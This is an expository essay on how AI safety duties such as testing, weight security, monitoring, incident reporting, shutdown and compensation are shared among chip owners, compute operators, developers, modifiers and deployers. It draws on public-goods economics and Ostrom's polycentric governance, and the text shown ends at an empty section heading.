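# Sharing Safety Duties Among Many AI Developers, Compute Owners and Deployers

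## Who holds the parts of an AI system, and which safety duties do they share?

AI systems that answer questions, write software or summarise medical records run on parts that belong to many firms, often in different countries. One company owns the chips, another may own the building that houses them, and others rent out the computing power, train the model, adapt it and deploy it. Each can prevent some harms but not others. AI safety is therefore partly a matter of deciding who tests the system, protects it from theft, monitors it in use, reports its failures, can switch it off, and pays when it injures someone.

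The division of safety duties depends a good deal on the difference between a model and a system. A developer is the firm or body that creates a model and decides whether and how to release it. In training, the developer adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program performs well. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that official definitions often leave the line between model and system unclear. It proposed its own, in which a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, and a system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction mattered in a Chinese case the paper describes, in which a court convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court put the fault with them rather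 than with the underlying model because components of the system around the model had elicited the material.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort the actors involved in AI into seven stages: chip companies, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. One company can work at several stages. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs applications on them. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore want policymakers to attach duties to the role a firm plays, whatever else that firm does.

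### Chips, buildings and rented computing

A handful of companies, mostly Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the chips for advanced AI. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines needed to make them. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95% and TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%, though their sources for these figures are several years old. A chip designer can refuse a sale, but after a sale it may not know who runs the chip. Its immediate customer can be a firm that only assembles servers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research institute Epoch AI.

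Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute (computing capacity) in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and that chips Google designed provide about three quarters of that.

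These percentages are a better guide to who controls compute than to who legally owns it. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, and warns that outside investors or the data centre's builder may own part of what it counts as a technology company's compute. Legal ownership is probably more spread out than the 71% suggests, and recent financing is spreading it further. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports that in November 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to pay for Nvidia chips and related equipment for SpaceX, the rocket company that had taken over the AI developer xAI. According to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), which relays an account by CNBC, a trust issues securities and passes the proceeds to a separate legal entity, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX.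 In December, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) put a larger arrangement, in which Apollo would finance chips and lease them to SpaceX, at up to $51.3 billion. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* describes a similar deal for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a special-purpose company backed by Apollo raised the money against chip leases.

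The compute owner, meaning whoever holds title to the chips or the data centre, may be a company with no engineers that sees mainly lease payments. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, discusses a $5 billion loan to xAI from 2025, under which the lenders may take over a cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it to other AI companies if xAI defaults. She argues that the lenders cannot observe how well the machines are running, or whether the staff who understand them are still there. Her newsletter essay is about credit risk, but the point also applies to safety. The lenders gain substantial power over the cluster after a missed payment, but dangerous use of the chips by a borrower who pays on time would not trigger it.

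The data centre itself, meaning the building and its power and cooling systems, may belong to a joint venture. Whoever runs the site can measure its electricity use, control who enters, and cut the power. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the largest training runs need thousands of chips in facilities that use a lot of power, some of which are visible in satellite images. These images can show outsiders that a facility exists, but very little about what it computes.

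Most developers get access to chips through a compute operator, the firm that runs the chips and rents or assigns their use. Cloud companies are the main example. They bill by usage, so they already measure the operations performed, the hours of chip time and the energy used. They can also revoke a customer's access in real time, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. No other holder upstream of the model can cut off access as quickly. However, a record of chip hours does not show what the customer is building, and closer inspection could expose training methods that the customer treats as trade secrets. The operator's direct customer may also rent the compute to others. For example, Epoch AI reports that Microsoft acquires some compute from smaller AI clouds and rents it to its own customers.

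Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61% of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with 26%, 19% and 16% respectively, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The year-on-year changes in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) imply a joint share of about 62% a year earlier, so newcomers have barely reduced it, although Amazon lost three points and Google gained three. These shares are only a rough guide to AI computing, because AI services make up only about a third of the revenue. SpaceX and Anthropic, newcomers with about 3% and 2% of the revenue, are also AI developers.

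Publicly owned compute is the exception. The United States' national laboratories run large clusters for science, including some AI research. Nvidia calls projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest "sovereign AI", and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. However, Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects. A government that doesn't own the chips will usually need a law or contract to have a say over them.

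### Weights, access and use

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come from a small group of developers, most of which rent computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute that five of them were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million), and the list includes no Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

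Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably goes to uses outside these five developers. Some of it is used to rank advertisements and recommend videos. Rules for frontier developers would cover the most capable models but leave out many chips, while rules for chip owners would also cover much activity unrelated to frontier models.

A developer mainly owns a file of weights. As long as the file is secret, the developer can decide who uses the model, correct it, or withdraw it. Ownership that depends on secrecy is fragile, though, because the file stays secret only while every copy is on well-guarded machines. A developer that rents compute has to load the weights onto machines that belong to someone else.

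Some developers instead publish their model's weights, which lets anyone copy, run and alter the model. The developer of such an open-weight model may still hold copyright or set licence terms, and it can take down the download page, but it cannot change or withdraw copies that others have already made. It also cannot see how people use copies on private machines. After publication, the developer can therefore no longer promise to monitor all use of the model or to withdraw it completely.

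With hosted access, the weights stay with the host. The customer sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the host returns the model's output. The customer has only a contractual right to use the model, which the host can suspend. The host can inspect requests, filter answers and close accounts, within the limits of its contracts and privacy law. It need not be the developer, since large cloud companies offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over the compute that runs its model on another company's service, and so be unable to move those chips to its own research.

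A downstream modifier often stands between the developer and the final user. This firm changes someone else's model, for instance by training it further, before using or selling it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the resulting system in its own work or service. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is divided among these parties. Developers know their model's limitations and known ways of failing, but not how people will use it. Downstream modifiers are often smaller and technically weaker, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Deployers understand their own use best but may never hear of defects found upstream. They can stop using the system at any time, but usually cannot repair the model.

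An outside testing contractor owns none of these parts. It sees only the model versions and records that the developer shares, and only while the contract runs. It can decline to endorse a model and, if its contract permits, can publish an unfavourable finding. It cannot stop a release unless a law or an agreement makes the release depend on its verdict.

### Five holders and one hospital

In a hypothetical case, developer A, in the United States, trains a model on chips that leasing company B owns and operator C runs in a data centre in Malaysia. Firm D, in Germany, modifies the model, and hospital group E, in France, uses D's version.

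| Party | Role | What it holds | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, United States | Developer | The original weights | Training records, its own test results | Release, and any access it hosts itself |
| B | Compute owner | Title to the chips | Lease payments | The lease, on the terms of the contract |
| C, Malaysia | Compute operator | The running machines and A's account | Chip hours, power use, the customer's name | A's work on C's machines |
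| D, Germany | Downstream modifier | The modified version | Its own changes and tests | Supply and updates of its version |
| E, France | Deployer | A contract with D | Staff, patients, results on the ward | Its own use |

A may either give D hosted access to the model or publish the weights. With hosted access, the modified model still runs on machines where A or its host can cut it off. If A publishes the weights, D has its own copy, which neither A nor C can reach. The patient bears any injury caused by the system's errors but has no row in the table because they hold none of these parts.

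### Duties for one holder and duties for several

Six duties recur in debates about such chains: testing, security, monitoring, incident reporting, shutdown and compensation. A single holder can carry out some parts of each duty alone. The other parts are shared duties, meaning their results depend on what several holders do.

A can test its own model for dangerous abilities before release without anyone's help. But D's further training may change the behaviour that A measured, and E's staff will use the system on patients whom neither firm had in mind. Reed and colleagues stress that a risk can arise from how components interact and stay hidden until the system is in use. A's good result is therefore only weak evidence that the hospital's system is safe.

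C can secure its own premises alone, but protecting secret weights is a weakest-link duty, meaning a shared duty whose result is set by the holder who does least. A thief needs only one complete copy and can steal it from a careless host as easily as from a careless developer. If A publishes the weights, they no longer need to be kept secret, although E must still protect its patients' records.

Each party can monitor only part of the system. C can notice an unusual burst of computing but doesn't know that it concerns a hospital. E can notice that a recommendation was wrong but may not know why. Each can immediately report what it saw without help from the others, so the duty to report an incident can rest with one party. Explaining the incident must be a shared duty because it requires records from several parties. Reed and colleagues observe that knowledge of risks stays inside separate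 firms, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) recommends that regulators require two-way channels between E and its suppliers, so that E learns what it needs about the model's development and can report faults to the supplier best placed to fix them.

An AI system is easier to shut down on one set of machines than everywhere it runs. E can switch off its own system, and C can end A's session. Withdrawing a model altogether requires the cooperation of every host that runs it. Once the weights are public, it also requires the cooperation of everyone with a copy, and nobody has a list of those people. Even a successful order against a service may leave the model unchanged. Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, and OpenAI regained permission by adding disclosures.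 Sun and colleagues remark that the data may already have been embedded in the model, and disclosures would not remove it.

Compensation is the duty that one holder can most clearly meet alone, since any of the five with enough money could cover an injured patient's whole loss. The question they share is who should bear the cost afterwards. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, and would also allocate responsibility to others according to their contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Ability to pay is a separate matter. B may hold the most valuable assets in the chain, but if it resembles the financing companies of 2026, its lenders probably have first claim on them.

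## Why do separate holders do too little for safety when each acts alone?

Suppose hospital group E reports a failure of its AI system in enough detail for others to learn from it. E pays for the staff time and risks some embarrassment, while every other hospital that uses the same model also benefits. Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it, and they usually expect people to provide too little of it. For example, an hour spent on such reports might cost 1 unit and bring a benefit of 0.4 units to each of five organisations, including the one that does the work. The hour is then worth 2 units to the five together, but no organisation spends it because its own benefit is less than the cost.

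The size of the shortfall depends on how the separate efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that the result is their sum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules, under which the result equals either the smallest effort or the largest one.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of the weakest-link rule. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a dike along their own piece of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so extra height on the other dikes does no good. The best-shot rule applies when one success is enough for everybody and anyone's effort might achieve it.

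AI safety has duties of all three kinds. Incident reports roughly follow the sum rule, since each one adds to what everybody knows. Keeping weights secret and withdrawing a model from service follow the weakest-link rule, since one careless or unwilling host can undo the work of the rest. Finding a defence is closer to the best-shot rule, because if one developer publishes a way to detect a new kind of attack, the others can use it without repeating the research. Many duties change kind partway through. For example, once a developer has found a defence, putting it in place follows the weakest-link rule, because every host has to install it and an attacker can go to any host that hasn't.

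Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets everyone's protection, than under the sum rule, where contributions add up. It tends to be worse under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. The difference comes from free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing. On Anarchia, Hirshleifer's weakest-link example of an island protected by dikes, an inhabitant can't free ride because neglecting their dike floods their own house too. Under best shot, one good defence removes everyone else's reason to pay for another. If the defence costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of five developers, it is worth 300 in total, but none of them would fund it alone. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule also explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since survival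 may then depend on each person doing their part.

Laboratory evidence supports the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules and report that the results strongly confirmed the theory. However, their subjects moved in sequence, which makes it easier to match a partner's contribution. AI companies rarely know what a supplier or rival spends on security, so the weakest-link result may be too optimistic for them.

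Even without free riding, a weakest-link good can fail for lack of trust. Brooks reproduces a game from a textbook by Hirshleifer and a co-author. Two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and if both do, each receives a benefit of 2, for a net gain of 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Both contributing is a stable outcome, and so is neither contributing, because in each case neither player would gain by changing course alone. (In a third stable outcome, each player contributes with a probability of one half.) According to the textbook, it is plausible that sensible players will settle on contributing, but nothing in the game guarantees it.

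The players in that game are identical, which makes agreement easier. Brooks also considers two islanders, one of whom is more afraid of the sea. Both end up with the dike that the less worried one wants, which is lower than would be best for the two together. If the less worried islander doesn't think any dike is worth building, the other has no reason to build along the coast either. Protecting model weights from theft looks like this case. The developer could lose its main asset, while the host might lose one customer and pay whatever damages its contract allows, so the host will want to spend less on security. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, shows that the problem persists when the participants start out alike but each knows only its own costs. The game again has several equilibria, and even the best of them is inefficient.

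Brooks's main objection is that islanders can wall in their own land. On a square island split in half between two owners, each has a coast as long as two sides of the square. A worried owner can add a third side across the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour then needs only two sides, so the pair build five sides where four would have protected the whole island. On this view, acting separately does not always lead to a flood, and part of the loss is unnecessary building.

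A developer could secure its weights by keeping them only on machines that it owns and guards. That would be expensive for developers that rent their hardware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also protect only the developer's own model, so the public would still be exposed if a thief took an equally dangerous model from a competitor.

### How a neighbour's neglect lowers the value of protection

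*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses probabilities to model this kind of problem. In one of its examples, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

Suppose each of n holders can suffer a loss L at most once. An unprotected holder has a probability p of suffering this loss through its own weakness, and each unprotected neighbour adds an independent probability q of causing it. Protection removes the holder's own risk but not the risk from its neighbours.

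If none of the n − 1 neighbours has protection, the chance that no trouble arrives from any of them is (1 − q)^(n−1). A protected holder therefore expects to lose L[1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)]. An unprotected one must also escape its own risk, and so expects to lose L[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^(n−1)]. The difference between the two is what protection is worth:

pL(1 − q)^(n−1)

Protection helps a holder only if its neighbours haven't already caused the loss. With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, protection is worth 100 to a holder with no neighbours, 80 to one with a single unprotected neighbour, and about 13 to one with nine. A holder with nine unprotected neighbours is in far more danger than one with none (its expected loss is about 879 if it is also unprotected), yet it has much less reason to spend on its own defences.

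With two holders and a protection cost of 90, each holder's total expected cost, including what it spends on protection, is as follows.

| | The other protects | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Holder protects | 90 | 290 |
| Holder does not protect | 100 | 280 |

If a holder's neighbour protects, the holder will too, because protecting costs 90 and not protecting costs 100. If the neighbour doesn't protect, the holder won't either, because protecting then costs 290 and not protecting costs 280. Both outcomes are stable, although each holder's cost is more than three times as high when neither protects. If each holder were sure the other would protect, both would do so without any further incentive.

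Assurance that the neighbour will protect is not always enough to make a holder protect too. If protection costs 150, each holder is better off without it whatever the other does, so neither protects and each expects to lose 280. Both would be better off if they each paid the 150 and were safe. At any cost between 100 and 280, each would gain by breaking a promise to protect, so only a penalty or a payment can make them keep it.

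If protection costs each of ten holders 90, a single refusal lowers its value to the other nine from 100 to 80, which is below the cost, so they all have reason to stop. A regulator would have to get nine of the ten to protect themselves before it could count on the last to follow unprompted. If protection cost 50, the regulator would need only six, since protection is worth about 51 to a holder when three others are unprotected. Making protection cheaper can therefore reduce the number of firms a regulator has to compel.

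This result assumes that the loss can happen only once. If each further breach did as much new damage as the first, protection would be worth 100 however careless the other holders were. Stolen weights fit the assumption fairly well, because a file can lose its secrecy only once, but patient records don't, because a second hospital's leak exposes different patients. The formula also assumes that the risks don't depend on what holders do, but a thief who finds one firm well protected may target another instead. Protection is then worth more to the firm that buys it, but part of that gain comes from shifting risk to other firms.

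### Too many vetoes

Joint measures can also fail because too many people have the right to refuse them. Michael Heller, a property lawyer, called this the tragedy of the anticommons in a 1998 article. He had noticed that many Moscow shops stood empty in the 1990s while traders sold from kiosks outside. So many bodies held rights over each shop that a tenant could not easily get all the permissions needed.

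James Buchanan and Yong Yoon modeled the idea mathematically in 2000. Suppose that outside researchers want to test the whole chain behind a medical AI system, and need access from its developer, compute owner, compute operator, downstream modifier and deployer. They would run 120 tests a year if access were free, and one fewer for each unit increase in the total price. Each holder sets its own fee.

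A holder that raises its fee by one unit collects one more unit on every remaining test but loses its fee on the test that no longer takes place. It stops raising the fee when the fee equals the number of tests, Q. If all n holders do this, the total price is nQ, so Q = 120 − nQ, which gives Q = 120/(n + 1), compared with 120 tests if permission were free. One owner of all the permissions would allow 60 tests, two separate owners would allow 40, and the five in this example would allow 20.

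The holders lose as well. The five charge 20 each and collect 2,000 in total, while a single owner would have charged 60 and collected 3,600. Each holder keeps all of its own fee increase, but the other four share the lost revenue when the increase drives researchers away. If the five appointed one agent to sell access for all of them, researchers would run three times as many tests and the holders would have more money to divide.

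In practice, an owner may require weeks of legal review or demand that parts of the findings be deleted, instead of charging a fee. The exact fraction then no longer applies, because delay earns nobody any revenue, but the obstacles still add up. A hold-out, an owner who refuses or delays to get better terms, can do more damage than a high fee, since one refusal stops the test altogether. Owners of real dikes and oil fields have long faced these difficulties, as a later section describes.

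Giving several parties a veto can be useful when the joint project is dangerous. If a developer, its host and an outside tester must all agree before a risky model goes into service, one cautious party can prevent the release. But if they must all agree to a safety test or a shared incident record, one uncooperative party can block that too. It therefore makes sense to require more parties to consent to a hazardous action than to an inspection of it.

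### A safety rule for one firm in the chain

Governments can require a minimum level of safety, but they must decide which firm the rule binds. A firm the rule leaves out may respond by doing less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game between a developer and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's model. The firms agree how to share the revenue before either invests. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the downstream firm can make it safer still.

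In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to a level s₀ at a cost of s₀². The downstream firm raises it to s₁ at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals s₁. If the firms share it equally, their profits are:

Developer: s₁/2 − s₀²

Downstream firm: s₁/2 − (s₁ − s₀)²

The downstream firm does best by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer, which can foresee this, also contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

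Suppose that a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.4 and places the duty on the downstream firm alone. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can contribute nothing and rely on the downstream firm to reach 0.4 by itself. The developer's revenue falls slightly, but its costs disappear, so its profit rises to 0.2. The downstream firm's profit shrinks to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

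With an equal split, this happens for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, and the floor has no effect. The range narrows as the developer's share of the revenue shrinks, and at 10% it runs from 0.475 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever both firms receive some of the revenue.

The loss of safety can be slight. In the paper's worked example, the safety floor is 0.49 and the firms bargain over the revenue split after learning of the rule. Safety drops by only 0.01, but the developer's share of the revenue rises from half to about 88%, and the downstream firm's profit falls to zero. In a further 49,686 solved games, where firms invest in performance as well as safety, some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining rules tested. These floors were set just below the unregulated level and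 fell mostly on the downstream firm.

In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer draws a comparison with a food-safety rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must do the final one.

Floors for both firms work much better in this model. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this with a promise, because once the developer had invested in safety, the downstream firm would have gained by adding less than it had agreed to. A binding rule prevents that, so both firms have a reason to want one.

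In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion about a rule that applies only to downstream firms. The paper models one developer and several downstream firms. The developer invests in safety first, and each firm then negotiates a fee for access to the AI model as it stands. The firms can add safety training before they compete with one another for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and more safety training by the developer or the firms makes accidents rarer.

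In this model, a safety floor for downstream firms never lowers the developer's investment and can raise it. If a firm would have to spend 4 to add a unit of safety itself, a developer that supplies the unit saves the firm that expense and, with equal bargaining power, can charge it 2 more for a subscription. With eight such customers, the developer earns 16 from a single improvement. A strict floor increases the amount of safety customers need, so the developer can sell them more.

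A higher safety floor makes the developer invest more when its model was already safe enough that downstream firms added nothing, and the new floor is above the model's current level of safety. If the firms were already adding safety of their own, they add more and the developer's investment stays the same. A very strict floor may make the product unprofitable, in which case firms stop using the model.

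Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses quadratic costs and doesn't represent competition and bargaining directly. The downstream firm's response to a careless developer seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated downstream firm adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, so a developer that cuts its investment lowers both the product's safety and its own revenue. The floor forces the downstream firm to make up the shortfall, which makes it profitable for the developer to invest less. Tsoy's firms aim for a certain total and fill any gap up to that level without being required to, so a floor below that total has no effect.

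The timing of the bargain also matters. A developer that has already agreed to a fixed share of revenue can't charge more for a model that saves customers compliance costs, but a developer that negotiates after building the model can. A partnership signed before training begins is probably closer to the first case, and a large customer negotiating for access to a finished model is closer to the second. A regulator would want to know which kind of contract is common before relying on a downstream rule alone.

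In Tsoy's model, competition pushes downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may still spend too little because it captures only part of what its work is worth to each firm. The firms would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates alone, so the public-good problem recurs within the supply chain. The model's remedies include a minimum standard for the developer and a subsidy.

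Both models are mathematical, and their predictions are not tested against the behaviour of actual AI companies. They assume that a regulator can measure safety and that firms obey the floor, although a developer and a regulator may disagree about whether an AI model is safe. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. In both models, firms invest in safety because it brings in revenue or reduces their costs, so they have no reason to invest in preventing harm to people who are neither customers nor able to claim damages. Neither model includes a compute owner or operator, whose security a developer may depend on and whose consent it may need.

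## What is polycentric governance, and when has it worked?

A joint safety effort does not need a single body in charge. Under polycentric governance, several partly independent centres of decision take account of one another within common rules. The idea grew out of an argument about American cities, where mid-century reformers wanted to merge each metropolitan area's many small, overlapping local governments into one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) reported that critics called the existing pattern a "crazy-quilt" and an "organized chaos", and that "Gargantua" was one name for the single dominant government the critics preferred. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that many formally independent bodies might still work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another, or took their disputes to a shared forum. Researchers would have to find out whether the bodies in any particular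 city did so.

Whether governance is polycentric or merely fragmented therefore depends on how the bodies deal with one another, not on how many there are. If the hospital group in the earlier example and the four firms behind its AI system each follow their own safety policy and tell the others nothing, governance is fragmented. It becomes polycentric if the developer changes what it does in response to the hospital's incident reports, the developer's warnings reach every host, and all of them accept somebody's ruling when they disagree.

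Polycentric governance also differs from delegation, in which a central authority hands out powers that it can take back. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) calls a system monocentric if one office holds the final power to make, enforce and change the rules. If a health ministry has regional offices inspect hospitals, the system still has one centre, because the ministry can overrule any office. In a polycentric system, each centre has limited powers of its own, and none has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Ostrom's main example was the United States constitution, which divides power between federal and state governments and among the branches of each.

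Vincent Ostrom listed three conditions for such systems to work efficiently: each public body should match the scale of the problem it handles, the bodies should cooperate where they would all gain, and they should have some way to settle conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules within which the centres act, a part of the idea he took from the scholar Michael Polanyi. Someone has to enforce those rules, so even a polycentric system needs officials who can impose sanctions. By this standard, AI companies' separate safety pledges do not yet amount to polycentric governance when nobody can enforce them.

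### Police departments and irrigation canals

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, tested the reformers' claims by studying police departments. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared large and small departments serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Using several measures of performance, they found no large centralised department that did better than the smaller ones.

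A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so a merger would have removed little duplication. The most efficient departments also produced more from the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. But radio communication and crime laboratories were more efficient where there were few suppliers. The best scale therefore depended on the task, which for AI might suggest a few well-equipped testing laboratories serving many local inspectors, although guarding model weights is a far less local task than patrolling a street.

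In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems and a state agency runs others. Wai Fung Lam compared them in 1998 on their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end in different seasons, and agricultural productivity. After allowing for environmental differences, Lam found that the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three. Researchers later found the same result in an enlarged database of 231 systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by the agency.

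The comparison could be misleading if the agency simply had the large, difficult systems. The researchers therefore added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones, so they could compare more medium-sized systems of both kinds. But nobody assigned the canals at random, and farmers who already cooperated well may have been more likely to keep control of theirs. The farmers also had regular contact with one another, held annual meetings, appointed their own monitors and punished people who broke the rules.

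### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom had hoped to identify the specific rules that make shared resources last. Her team screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and similar resources, but the rules that went with success varied so much from place to place that she gave up the search. In 1990 she proposed eight broader design principles instead, which long-lasting arrangements tended to share and failed ones to lack:

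1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more pay more of the cost.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
6. Users have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes.
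7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within wider ones, in several layers.

*Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) reviewed 112 studies of these principles. Elinor Ostrom later reported that two-thirds of these studies confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. She thought some of the dissenting studies had read the principles too rigidly. The published version, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), analysed 91 studies and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. It also reworded the principles, for example by making monitoring the users and monitoring the resource separate requirements.

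The review is good evidence that the principles tend to accompany survival. It is weaker evidence about which principles an arrangement could do without, since the successful systems had most of them but not always all. Other research suggests that monitoring is especially important. Among 178 groups of forest users, more monitoring was associated with denser forest, even after researchers controlled for how formally organised the groups were and how much they depended on the forest. Legal protection alone seemed to matter less. A comparison of 163 forests, 76 of them officially protected, found no statistical difference in density between the protected forests and the rest.

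### How well AI fits the principles

Group boundaries are fairly clear at the top of the AI supply chain, where there are few major compute owners and frontier developers, but not for open-weight models, whose holders are unknown. Membership also changes as the technology does. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at two Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed compute threshold. A regulator using that definition would have to keep deciding which firms it covers.

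The report would divide duties according to each party's actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. This resembles Elinor Ostrom's principle that rules should suit local conditions. Sharing costs in proportion to benefits is harder, because a company that hosts another firm's model weights pays to protect them while others get most of the benefit.

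Monitoring AI development is difficult because much of it is secret. A farmer can often see when a neighbour takes too much water, but a compute operator's usage records don't show what a customer is building. Developers also have security reasons to hide their weaknesses. An outside monitor would need to be given the kind of access that farmers have because they live near the canal.

A compute operator could fairly easily apply graduated sanctions to its customers, starting with a warning, then lowering usage limits, suspending the account and finally closing it. A mild first penalty suits a late incident report, but not carelessness that lets someone steal dangerous weights, because no later, harsher penalty can make the weights secret again. Differences in power are also a problem, since a cloud company may hesitate to suspend one of its largest customers. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic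 and also competes with it, so Anthropic might suspect the motives behind any penalty SpaceX imposed.

Other principles fit poorly too. Patients have no say when a hospital and its supplier write their contract. The compute operator and the downstream modifier may have no contract with each other, and so no agreed place to take a dispute. Competition law may also limit the common restrictions that competing firms can agree on, which could leave them less free to make their own rules than the farmers in Nepal were.

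The wider layers of governance are also incomplete. The World Internet Conference report assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were stronger in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. So in most of these countries, a hospital would probably have no dependable national system for reporting a failure.

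A government could work on secrecy and missing institutions, but it would be harder to recreate the personal ties that helped Elinor Ostrom's communities. She, Roy Gardner and James Walker ran laboratory experiments in which eight players each decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. The group would earn the most by putting in 36 tokens in total, while the standard theory of self-interested players predicted 64. Players who could not communicate put in even more. Players who could talk face to face did much better, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. Groups that talked and also chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible return, after subtracting the fines.

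The heads of the leading AI developers are few enough to talk in this way. The many firms that modify and deploy their models are more like the players who could not communicate, and would probably need outside enforcement. But weak enforcement can make things worse. In a field experiment in Colombia, some villagers had to limit the time they spent in a forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. They took more from the forest than villagers who had no limit but could talk to each other.

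AI also differs from a canal in who suffers when governance fails. Farmers who share a canal benefit from their own restraint. But if an AI system helps criminals attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on people outside the firms that built and hosted it. Those firms could cooperate well and still agree on precautions too weak to protect outsiders. Public bodies would have to represent those outsiders and have the power to reject the firms' agreements.

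### One centre or many?

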